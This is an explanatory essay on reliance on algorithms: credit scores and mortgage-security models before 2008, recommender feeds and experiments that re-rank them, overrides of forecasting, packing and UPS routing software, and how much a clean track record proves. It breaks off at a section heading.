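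Scores are also less informative about people with thin files, which contain few accounts or a short history. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that widely used American credit scores are noisier predictors of default for historically under-served groups, mainly because their files contain less useful data, not because the formulas fit them badly. A noisy score can still be right on average. Two groups with scores of 100 points may both repay at odds of 10 to 1, but everyone in one group may be close to those odds, while the other mixes people at 40 to 1 with people at 3 to 1. Lenders cannot tell from the score which borrowers in the mixed group are reliable.

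Blattner and Nelson estimate that if credit scores were as precise for disadvantaged groups as for others, the gap in mortgage approval rates would shrink by about half. More complex statistical methods do not supply the missing data. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster and colleagues compared traditional default models with machine learning on American mortgage records and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning.

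### From single loans to whole pools

Investors in mortgage securities had to ask how many loans in a pool would default together. A typical deal divided the payments from thousands of mortgages into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbed the first losses, and the top one lost money only after losses had wiped out every tranche below it. The top tranche could therefore be much safer than the average loan, as long as the loans did not all default at once.

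The Gaussian copula is a family of models for calculating that danger. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, describe its use for estimating the probability of different levels of loss on a pool of loans or bonds. In a simple version, each loan has a hidden number X:

X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M is the same for every loan and represents shared conditions such as the state of the economy. Z is separate for each loan and represents private misfortunes such as illness. Both are random draws from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. A loan defaults if its X falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets to match the expected default rate. The correlation ρ ranges from 0, where loans default independently, to 1, where the loans in a pool of identical mortgages either all default or all survive.

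Suppose a top tranche loses money only if more than 20 percent of the loans in a very large pool default. The formula gives these results:

| Expected default rate | Correlation ρ | Chance that the top tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.05 | about 1 in 9,000 |
| 5 percent | 0.30 | about 1 in 23 |
| 15 percent | 0.05 | about 1 in 6 |

The tranche is the same in all three rows, but it looks almost riskless or plainly dangerous depending on two figures the modeller has to estimate. Recent American data were a poor guide to both figures because they included no steep nationwide fall in house prices.

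Bankers then bought lower-rated tranches from many mortgage deals, pooled them and divided the pool into new tranches, creating collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, reported in 2011 that about 80 percent of these new tranches received the top rating, AAA, although the tranches in the pool generally had lower ratings. CDOs relied on the lower-rated tranches not failing together. But tranches that have lost their cushion against losses are all exposed to the same risk, a nationwide fall in house prices.

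### Why investors trusted the ratings

Investors had all three kinds of reasons to rely on credit ratings. The rating agencies had a long record with company bonds, where AAA ratings had rarely proved wrong, and they used the same letter grades for the new products. Other investors used the ratings too, so a security rated AAA was easy to resell. The commission found that some investors had to use ratings, and rules on how much capital financial firms must hold also depended on them. A bank that distrusted a security's high rating could still benefit from the lower capital requirement that came with it.

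But the agencies' record came from a different type of bond. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports that S&P put the chance of an AAA-rated CDO failing within five years at 0.12 percent, or about 1 in 850. About 28 percent of them defaulted. Moody's, another large agency, gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. A downgrade is not a default, and many ordinary AAA mortgage securities eventually repaid most of what they owed, though the CDOs did far worse. Prices collapsed well before the final losses were known. An index based on insurance against losses on AAA subprime securities fell by about 45 percent in the eight months from July 2007.

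The copula was only partly to blame. The bottom row of the table shows that a wrong default rate can do as much damage as a wrong correlation, and the default rates came from separate models of individual mortgages. Those models relied on recorded facts such as credit scores and ignored changes in lenders' incentives. A lender that sells a mortgage within weeks has much less reason than a bank that keeps it for 30 years to check whether the borrower's job is secure, or to ask about anything else that the buyer's model leaves out. A borrower with a score of 640 in 2006 could thus look identical in the data to one from 1998 whom the lender had checked more carefully.

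### The modellers who knew better

Many of the people who worked with the Gaussian copula knew that it was weak. *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) draws on the same 114 interviews with market participants as their other article. They found that quants, the modellers in banks, were not "model dopes" who believed whatever the software produced. Some were highly critical of the copula, but nearly all kept using it.

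MacKenzie and Spears attribute this to the organisation's use of the model for communication, risk control and especially setting bonuses. The "P&L" in their title means profit and loss. A trader who has sold a complicated product wants the bank to record the expected profit now, because this year's bonus depends on it. The bank's accountants and risk controllers must first accept a value, and they accept one from an established model more readily than one from a quant's unfamiliar improvement. Traders at different banks also need a common way of quoting prices, so a quant who switched alone to a more accurate model would have lost the ability to deal with them.

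Some of the criticism may partly reflect hindsight, but the copula's users had a warning in 2005, when tranche prices moved in ways they had not prepared for. They kept using the model after this episode, which traders called the correlation crisis. MacKenzie and Spears suspect that all widely used models for pricing such products help firms coordinate, and that the copula was unusual only because its users' low opinion of it made this role easy to see.

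In *Recipe for Disaster*, a widely read *Wired* article, Salmon (2009) puts more weight on managers' ignorance. He writes that the managers who could have slowed things down did not understand the quants' arguments, and that the banks were making too much money to stop. The two explanations fit different people in the same bank. A clearer account of the model might have helped the managers, but it would have done little for quants who already understood its faults and had no practical alternative.

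### Scores and models in use today

Mortgage lenders are still slow to change credit scores. In 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie and Freddie, approved two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, to succeed the older FICO versions. Only in July 2025 did the agency announce that lenders could use VantageScore, which the three big bureaus own jointly, as an alternative to the old FICO score. The requirement to use approved scores comes more from the buyers of mortgages than from bank supervisors. The OCC (2026), which regulates America's national banks, has withdrawn its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, and its new general guidance on models sets no enforceable standards.

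*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 46 percent of those using or planning to use AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, mainly because they knew less about models they had bought than about models they had built. Another 34 percent claimed a "complete understanding". Since firms graded themselves, their true understanding may well be lower. Of the firms already using AI, 81 percent applied some method of explaining its output, but the most common method only ranks how much each input mattered, which does not amount to understanding the model.

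Firms have since come to rely more on outside suppliers. Of the 196 firms that answered the 2026 survey, 86 percent used AI, up from 75 percent two years earlier. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions, however, that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed. Third parties supplied 39 percent of the AI systems and 53 percent of those with the greatest potential impact, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In 2024 they supplied about a third of all uses. If bought models remain harder to understand, firms probably now understand less of what they run. Leaving a supplier may also be difficult. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for doing without them.

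Many bankers say they would give up explainability for better results. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, a research firm, with the software companies SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI to banks. Sixty-three percent would use a black-box model if it brought better performance, returns or liquidity than one they could explain. But only 19 percent of the banks monitored in real time whether their models were drifting. At least 44 percent of the banks therefore had leaders who would use a black box but did not have real-time monitoring for drift. Periodic checks may be enough for loans, where defaults take years to appear, but they give a later warning when borrowers or markets change quickly.

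## How did people come to depend on recommendation systems?

A lender can eventually compare a credit score with what the borrower repaid, but someone who opens Netflix or X has no comparable way to check the recommendation system, or recommender, that picked the films or posts she sees. She probably didn't choose the system either, because the company made it the default.

Companies built recommenders because they had more to offer than anyone could look through. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), who both worked at Netflix, describe the problem in *The Netflix Recommender System*. Television viewers used to choose among perhaps 10 to 20 favourite channels. Netflix members had a far larger catalogue, but they typically lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. If they had found nothing appealing by then, they were much more likely to leave.

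When Netflix was sending out DVDs by post, it tried to predict how many stars a member would give a film, since a rating was the main sign that she had watched it. With streaming, the company could see what people played, when they played it and where they gave up, and it stopped relying mainly on predicted ratings. Economists would call this a move from stated preferences (what people say they want) towards revealed preferences (what their behaviour implies they want). Much of the argument over recommenders concerns the gap between the two.

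Social media feeds originally showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Twitter added a ranking algorithm in 2016, and users could still choose a chronological feed after the company became X in 2023. That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues asked 4,965 active American users which feed they had been using (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Seventy-six percent had been using the ranked feed, which was the default.

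### How a recommender ranks

When a user opens a ranked feed, the software gathers recent posts from accounts she follows and some from accounts she doesn't. It then predicts how likely she is to respond to each post in various ways. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether she would like it or comment on it.

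The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. With three invented posts and three kinds of response, the formula might be:

score = 1 × chance of a like + 5 × chance of a reply + 2 × chance of lingering

| Post | Like | Reply | Linger | Score if replies count 5 | Score if replies count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post about an election | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
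| Long article about rents | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

When replies have a weight of 5, the angry post ranks first and the photo last. If an engineer lowers the weight to 1, the article ranks first and the angry post last. The angry post ranks first at any weight above 3 and last at any weight below 1.5.

The predictions are the same in both cases and could all be perfectly accurate, so their accuracy doesn't show which order is better for the user. That depends on the weights, which reflect what the company wants more of.

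Finally, the software records what the user does and learns from it. These records are biased because people respond more to whatever is at the top. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed that recommends posts about academic papers on the social network Bluesky, found that users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that never appeared higher than fifth. If the angry post goes to the top and collects replies there, the system may treat them as evidence that it ranked the post correctly, although the post got some of them because of its position. One way to correct for this is to occasionally vary the order at random, as Netflix's recommender does.

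In 2015, Netflix's homepage typically had about 40 rows of up to 75 videos each. Different algorithms filled different rows, and another algorithm chose which rows to show and in what order.

### What a user can learn from her own experience

Suppose a Netflix member enjoys what she watches on seven evenings out of ten. That record may well be why she trusts the recommendations. Each evening she looks at perhaps 20 of the roughly 7,000 titles in the American catalogue, and she doesn't know whether a plain list of popular films would have given her six good evenings or eight. A bank likewise doesn't know whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, but it knew beforehand that it would judge its loans by repayment.

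A Netflix member has no single fixed goal. She may want to relax, to learn something or to be asleep by eleven, and Netflix mostly observes whether she kept watching and kept paying. A social media user is in a worse position because she doesn't pay for the service, so she can't express dissatisfaction by cancelling a subscription. Twitter published its source code in 2023, but a user who read it wouldn't have known which posts the software had left out of her feed.

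A user's satisfaction with her feed is evidence that it is tolerable. To find out whether it is better than another feed, someone has to show the other feed to her or to similar users.

### How much viewing runs through recommendations

The best-known figure comes from Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who wrote that Netflix's recommender influenced the choice of about 80 percent of the hours people streamed, while the other 20 percent came from search. Members used the homepage to find two of every three hours they streamed.

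These are the company's own figures, they are more than ten years old, and "influenced" is a broad term. The recommender included the algorithm behind the Continue Watching row, so a member who resumed a series would presumably have counted towards the 80 percent.

A newer study asks what would happen without the recommendations. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a statistical model to the viewing of 2 million American Netflix users and simulated other ways of choosing what to recommend. They measured engagement as the chance that a user watches anything on Netflix on a given day. If engagement with the current system is 100, the model predicts these levels for the alternatives:

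| Recommendations chosen by | Predicted engagement |
|---|---|
| Current system | 100 |
| Matrix factorisation, the kind of method Netflix used ten years earlier | 96 |
| Popularity | 88 |
| Chance | 84 |

According to this model, even random recommendations would reduce Netflix's engagement by only about a sixth. That is a large loss for a business, but much smaller than the 80 percent figure suggests. The 80 percent figure is a share of hours watched, while the model measures days with any viewing. More importantly, people who find nothing in their recommendations can search or settle for something else, so most viewing can pass through a recommender without depending on it.

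The study also explains why people so often watch what Netflix recommends. It compares viewers who are recommended a title with average viewers who aren't. The first group is more likely to watch it, and about 51 percent of that gap exists because they were already more interested in the title. Another 7 percent is the effect that showing the title would have on anybody. The remaining 42 percent arises because a recommendation has more effect on the people Netflix picks for it than on others.

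All but one of the researchers worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the other had been a paid contractor. They did check the model against a real experiment in which Netflix made a random set of titles more prominent. The model's predictions of which other titles people would give up correlated at 0.86 with what happened. This is good evidence for the model over short periods, but weaker evidence of what members would do after a year of random recommendations, when some might have cancelled.

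### What users believe about their feeds

Many people used ranked feeds for years without knowing it. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues reported in 2015 that 25 of the 40 Facebook users they studied were unaware that software filtered their News Feed. Some had thought that friends were hiding posts from them. The sample was small, and feed filtering has received a lot of publicity since.

People now seem to have firmer opinions about feeds in general. Milli and colleagues cite a survey in which American adults said that social media platforms amplify negative and hostile content and should not. But people can hold such opinions without being able to tell what is happening in their own feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of some of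 their 1,256 participants for a week, then asked all of them whether the extension had affected their experience. About 74 percent had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. The 74 percent includes control participants, whose feeds were unchanged, so it overstates how many people missed a change. The wrong guesses are what one would expect from people who can see only the result of a ranking.

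### What happens when researchers change the ranking

The most direct way to test whether people depend on a ranked feed is to remove the ranking. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test, run on Facebook and Instagram with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 American election. The researchers moved a sample of consenting users from the default feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active on them. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both, though less uncivil content on Facebook.

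The experiment detected no effect on affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other political party and its supporters. Cunningham (2023) calculates that this experiment and two related ones on Facebook could rule out effects larger than about 0.03 standard deviations after about six weeks. He notes that each participant's friends kept their usual feeds. He roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, though he doubts for other reasons that social media is the main cause of American polarization. The same limitation applies to time spent, because people would post different things if everyone had a chronological feed, and nobody knows how long users would stay.

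Gauthier and colleagues tested the effect of switching feeds in both directions on X, without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 82 percent of those moved to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The move also raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among users who started on the ranked feed, moving to the chronological feed lowered the index by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

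Facebook and Instagram users cut back their use noticeably when they lost algorithmic ranking, but X users hardly did. One possible reason is that the X study relied on self-reported use. Another is that X users were already following worthwhile accounts, which they had found partly through the ranking.

The political results show the same asymmetry. Switching the ranking on moved opinions on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that such effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks. But most of the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

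Other experiments keep a ranked feed but change the ranking. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For one group they moved these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent. This group then rated the other party about 2 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and reported less anger and sadness when surveyed while scrolling. The time they spent on X and how often they shared posts did not measurably change, but the experiment lasted only a week, and a larger study might have found a small difference.

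*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer experiment, with 9,386 people over up to six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X simultaneously, using one of five alternative rankers. One moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. On average, the five rankers reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X.

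In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford quotes Stray as saying that the researchers don't know why the platforms differ. Stafford guesses that X had promoted infuriating content so heavily that users found the alternatives a relief. That fits the numbers, but nobody has tested it. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used a phone still got the ordinary feed there.

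### What people click and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with users' own judgments. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in a mixed order, without knowing which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

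Readers liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political tweets in the ranked feed less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets expressed much more anger, and ranked tweets in general left readers with a worse opinion of the other side. Twitter had found in internal experiments that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

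A feed that simply follows what people say they value has a drawback, because it can show them less from their political opponents. When the researchers picked the ten tweets that each user said she valued most, the result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards her own. Hostility towards her opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and few of those from the other side may have been civil, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

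### Do people stay because the feed serves them?

A company can argue that people use its recommender because it finds things they like, but they may instead use it because it holds their attention whether or not they value what they see, and because they have few other places to go. Time spent doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A user may leave a chronological feed sooner than a recommended one because it has less that she wants or less that catches her eye.

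The case for the first explanation is strongest at Netflix. Members pay every month and can cancel, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt credit years of work on recommendations with reducing monthly cancellations by several percentage points. Zielnicki and colleagues found that targeting accounts for far more of the effect of recommendations than mere exposure does, which suggests that people don't just watch whatever is put in front of them. For social media, the supporting evidence includes users' slight overall preference for ranked tweets. Participants in the experiment by Stray and colleagues also reported slightly worse experiences with rankers that researchers had designed to be good for them, an awkward result for critics of the platforms.

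The evidence for capture comes mostly from political content, where Twitter's ranking selected tweets that users valued less while increasing the time they spent on the platform. This is hard to explain if people stay only because the feed serves them. But anger alone doesn't explain why people keep scrolling very well either, because moving hostile posts down did not shorten visits to X in either re-ranking experiment.

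Both explanations are probably true of the same feed, but for different posts. A user can be glad of how the feed ranks posts about her hobbies and worse off because of how it ranks posts about politics. Since both kinds of post come in one list, she can't accept one ranking without the other.

These experiments are less informative about the lack of alternatives, because they only compared ways of ordering posts on platforms people already used. None offered participants another network with the same friends on it. Even going back to a chronological feed on X may not restore what a user had before. After seven weeks with the ranking switched on, the people in the study by Gauthier and colleagues had followed new accounts, and their chronological feeds contained about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

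## How did planners, warehouses and drivers come to depend on logistics software?

A planner at a food company can score her software's forecast and her own against the same outcome, a check that a Netflix member cannot make. Suppose the program forecasts sales of 600 cases of soup next month and she changes the figure to 650. If the company sells 580, she can see that the program's forecast was closer. She can compare the two this way because her choice of forecast has little effect on how much soup people want.

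Companies use such forecasts to decide how much stock to order. Other programs work out which box a worker should pack, who gets which job and the order of a driver's deliveries. Users often see the result, such as an empty shelf or a van that comes back late, and many may override the software. But a driver who follows the software's route never learns how long her own route would have taken. Forecasts therefore offer the most direct evidence on overriding, while researchers need experiments to study it in stock, packing and route decisions.

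### Changing the forecast

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Three made medicines, food and cleaning products, and the fourth was a national retailer. In an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 percent of their software's forecasts, while the retailer changed only 8 to 14 percent. The retailer's four forecasters probably had no time to change more, since they had more than 26,000 forecasts to make every week (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*).

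A change improves a forecast only if sales end up closer to the new figure than to the old one. The planner raised the soup forecast from 600 cases to 650, so her change would have helped only if sales had exceeded 625. If sales had been 610, she would have been right that the original forecast was too low, but her change would still have made it less accurate. Actual sales were 580, so she increased the error from 20 cases to 70.

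The manufacturers' results, with errors as a percentage of actual sales, were:

| Direction of change | Number of changes | Average error, software | Average error, after change | Median error, software | Median error, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1 | 39.6 | 20.2 | 17.6 |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9 | 26.6 | 20.7 | 15.7 |

Downward changes helped a great deal. Upward changes lowered the median error but raised the average, so some of them must have made the error much larger. About 34 percent of upward changes went in the wrong direction, compared with 28 percent of downward ones.

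Larger changes were also more likely to go in the right direction. Among the larger half, 74 percent of upward changes and 79 percent of downward changes did so, against 55 and 63 percent among the smaller half. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that it takes some nerve to make a large change, so forecasters do it only with good reason. Many small changes looked like tweaks by people who wanted to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then approve the later ones with little scrutiny once they are tired. Fildes and Goodwin blame the upward mistakes on optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

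The averages are somewhat biased against upward changes. If a company forecasts 30 and sells 10, its error is 200 percent, but if it forecasts 10 and sells 30, its error is only 67 percent. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, warn that many common error measures are unsuitable for judging such changes. But downward changes also go in the wrong direction less often, and that measure doesn't have this problem.

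Overall, the changes reduced the manufacturers' average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that the gain would have been over 20 points if the forecasters had made only downward changes. That figure seems to cover only the forecasts that were lowered. Spread over all 7,405 changed forecasts, the gain comes to about 9 points, still more than twice what the forecasters achieved.

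The retailer's upward changes doubled the average error from 32 to 65 percent, but its forecasters were often estimating how much stock was needed rather than how much would sell. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and the researchers then scored the 550 as a prediction of sales. The software was also a weak benchmark, since repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate, on average, than either the software or the forecasters.

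Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) found a similar pattern in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward changes, particularly large ones, typically improved it.

### Keeping a product on the shelf

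A company can check afterwards whether a forecaster's change improved a forecast, but it can't see what a shop would have earned without a product it kept in stock. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports how a retailer of car parts dealt with this problem. The retailer's software flagged products for removal from particular stores, and its merchants could override the software and keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a randomly chosen 15 percent or so of the stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

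The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining ones. In most of the study's additional checks, the gain on a growing product was about two and a half to four times the loss on a mature or declining one. For the overall effect to be negative, growing products must have been a small minority.

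A growing product has a short sales history for the software to learn from, while a merchant may know, for example, that a popular car is reaching the age at which a particular part wears out. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test what the merchants knew. Its results do suggest that the company would do better to allow overrides only for growing products than to allow or forbid all overrides.

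Store managers also override the timing of orders. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on software that recommends orders to shops, found that managers constantly put off recommended orders and rushed to place orders when the software recommended none.

### Departing from the packing instructions

Workers in warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba receive instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and that doing so increased packing time.

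They distinguish two reasons why workers depart from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes a worker has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For instance, she may see that a coat folds smaller than its recorded size. In other cases the instructions are too complicated. The algorithm is designed to fill boxes tightly, and a worker who can't or won't reproduce its exact arrangement uses a larger box.

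The researchers then redesigned the algorithm to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and to adjust the instructions for those packages in advance. In an experiment that randomly assigned orders to the old or new version, workers switched boxes for 29.5 percent of these packages under the old version and 23.8 percent under the new one. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5 percent. The change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year (Miller, 2020, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*).

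The time saved is the more convincing result, because an algorithm can always reduce overrides by recommending what people would have done anyway, and that alone doesn't improve the packing. Even with the redesign, workers switched boxes for nearly a quarter of the packages it targeted.

### When the person knows something

An override can add value when the person has information that the software lacks and that is important enough to change the answer. If a supermarket chain phones the soup company to say it will stop stocking the soup next month, the planner should cut the forecast, because the past sales in her program don't reflect the call. If she merely thinks the sales curve looks too flat, she is using the same data as the software and is probably worse at reading it. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, from a forecasting textbook, gives much the same advice.

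However, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence in the 147,000 forecasts that people made good use of information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. People also readily invent reasons for random movements in sales, so a planner's belief that she has a good reason to change a forecast is poor evidence that she does.

Companies could test this by recording the reason for every change and checking later which kinds of reason had led to better forecasts. In a survey of 149 forecasters that Fildes and Goodwin cite, 69 percent of the companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Without such a record, a manager can't tell whether a planner changed a forecast because of information from a phone call or because they disliked the look of the curve.

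### How UPS made drivers follow the route

*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the American delivery company UPS built ORION, a program that gives each driver an order for her stops. Holland, Levis and their colleagues all worked for UPS, so this is the company's own account. UPS built the program even though it had good reason to think its drivers knew things its software didn't account for. Some had driven the same route for 25 years, according to Machine Learning Times.

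From the 1970s, UPS engineers drew up a "base route" for each small area, a fixed path past every street. Drivers roughly followed it, using their judgment to skip streets or to reach an urgent delivery on time. The workers who loaded the vans had to memorise one to three of these routes. In 2003 UPS began to computerise the system. Loaders could now read a package's van and shelf from a printed label, and drivers got their list of stops from a handheld device. Loaders no longer had to memorise the routes, so people had begun to depend on the software before it optimised any routes.

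The first version of the routing algorithm saved money in laboratory tests but failed on the road. The development team drove the routes by car for several months and concluded that drivers couldn't use them. The order of stops changed too much from day to day and ignored how the van was loaded, so a driver would have lost time searching for packages. The algorithm also scheduled deliveries to some businesses near the end of the day, when the driver was supposed to be collecting packages from them. The maps contained errors too. UPS stopped the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or give it up.

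The team then examined what made a route usable and found that UPS had few written rules about it, even after about a century of deliveries. The team limited how far a stop could move from its usual place on the base route, and added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *UPS expects to save more than 15 million gallons of fuel* reports that UPS found further rules by asking senior drivers to "beat the computer". Much of the drivers' private knowledge thus became part of the program.

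UPS's 2008 trial of ORION at a centre with about 20 drivers in York, Pennsylvania, showed no overall improvement at first. Results became good only after staff corrected the data and maps and trained the drivers and managers. UPS repeated the trial at two more centres and then at eight others. The number of drivers using ORION rose from 21 in 2008 to 268 in 2011 and 38,456 in 2015, and the company expected to reach all 55,000 of its American drivers by the end of 2016.

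Chiappinelli writes in *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation* that many people at UPS did not believe its routing algorithm, ORION, could improve on decades of driving experience, and that some of ORION's routes seemed counterintuitive even to veteran drivers. *Looking Under the Hood*, a case study by the sustainability organisation BSR, says that the most important remedy was to change how drivers and their managers measured success. Executives played a game in which they tried to find a better route than the computer's. Every driver took two simulated ORION rides in their own van before having to follow the new routes.

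UPS put the cost of building and deploying ORION at more than $295 million and expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year. Jack Levis, a senior director at UPS, told Transport Topics, in *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, that cutting one mile per driver per day saves $50 million a year, and early sites saved seven to eight miles per route. At eight miles, the saving would be $400 million, so the upper estimate assumes that the other sites would save about as much as the early ones.

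Drivers may still depart from the route. UPS encourages them to use their own judgment, and Dataversity reports that some still do better than ORION. But other work now relies on the software. Planners use its time estimates to decide how many packages each van should carry, and they have redrawn base routes in response to its results. UPS runs two identical data centres so that one can take over immediately if the other fails. A later version of ORION, which UPS announced for a network of more than 66,000 routes, recalculates the order of stops during the day. Drivers therefore have less chance to check the whole plan for mistakes in the morning.

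### Do people lose the skill?

A driver can correct a bad route only if she still knows the area. INFORMS (2016), an operations research society, quotes a driver in a UPS video who liked that ORION told him exactly how to drive to his first stop and back from his last. He said he now made 115 to 118 stops in the time that 110 used to take. His remarks don't show whether he could still plan the day himself, and the best evidence on that comes from ordinary satellite navigation.

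In a 2020 study, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested the spatial memory of 50 regular drivers. Those who had used GPS more over their lives were worse at finding their way through a virtual environment without it. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in the meantime. Heavy users did not seem to have taken up GPS because they thought they had a poor sense of direction, which counts against the most obvious alternative explanation. But the researchers did not assign people to use or avoid GPS, and they retested only 13. A 2024 meta-analysis by Laura Miola and colleagues also linked GPS use to a poorer sense of direction, mostly from correlations that cannot show which came first.

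Experiments show a more limited effect. In a study published in 2008, Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk through a city either with a GPS device or after someone had shown them the way. The GPS users later drew less accurate maps of the routes. This is good evidence that people learn less about a route when a device guides them, but it doesn't show that their general ability to navigate declines.

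Delivery drivers may be better protected than these participants, because they visit much the same streets every day and would learn them with or without guidance. This is less certain for new drivers who have only ever followed ORION. UPS could preserve the skill by having every driver plan her own route on one working day in twenty. If UPS's estimate of the savings is right, this would cost about $15 million to $20 million a year and also show where drivers still know better than ORION.

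## How much can a track record prove, and when does it mislead?

How much a good record proves depends on how many cases it covers and on whether a failure would have shown up in it.

### Counting clean trials

The easiest record to interpret is a series of independent trials under unchanging conditions. Suppose a warehouse scanner has read n labels and never misread one. If it misreads a share p of labels in the long run, the chance of n correct readings in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

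(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 correct readings, the scanner could still plausibly misread 1 label in 100. To show that it misreads fewer than 1 in 10,000, the warehouse needs about 30,000 correct readings in a row.

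The 95 percent describes the test, not the probability that the scanner is good. If the scanner misread 1 in 10,000 labels or more, a test of 30,000 would produce at least one misreading at least 95 percent of the time. A single misreading in n labels raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n, so the warehouse would then need about 47,000 labels to support the same claim.

### When failures are very rare

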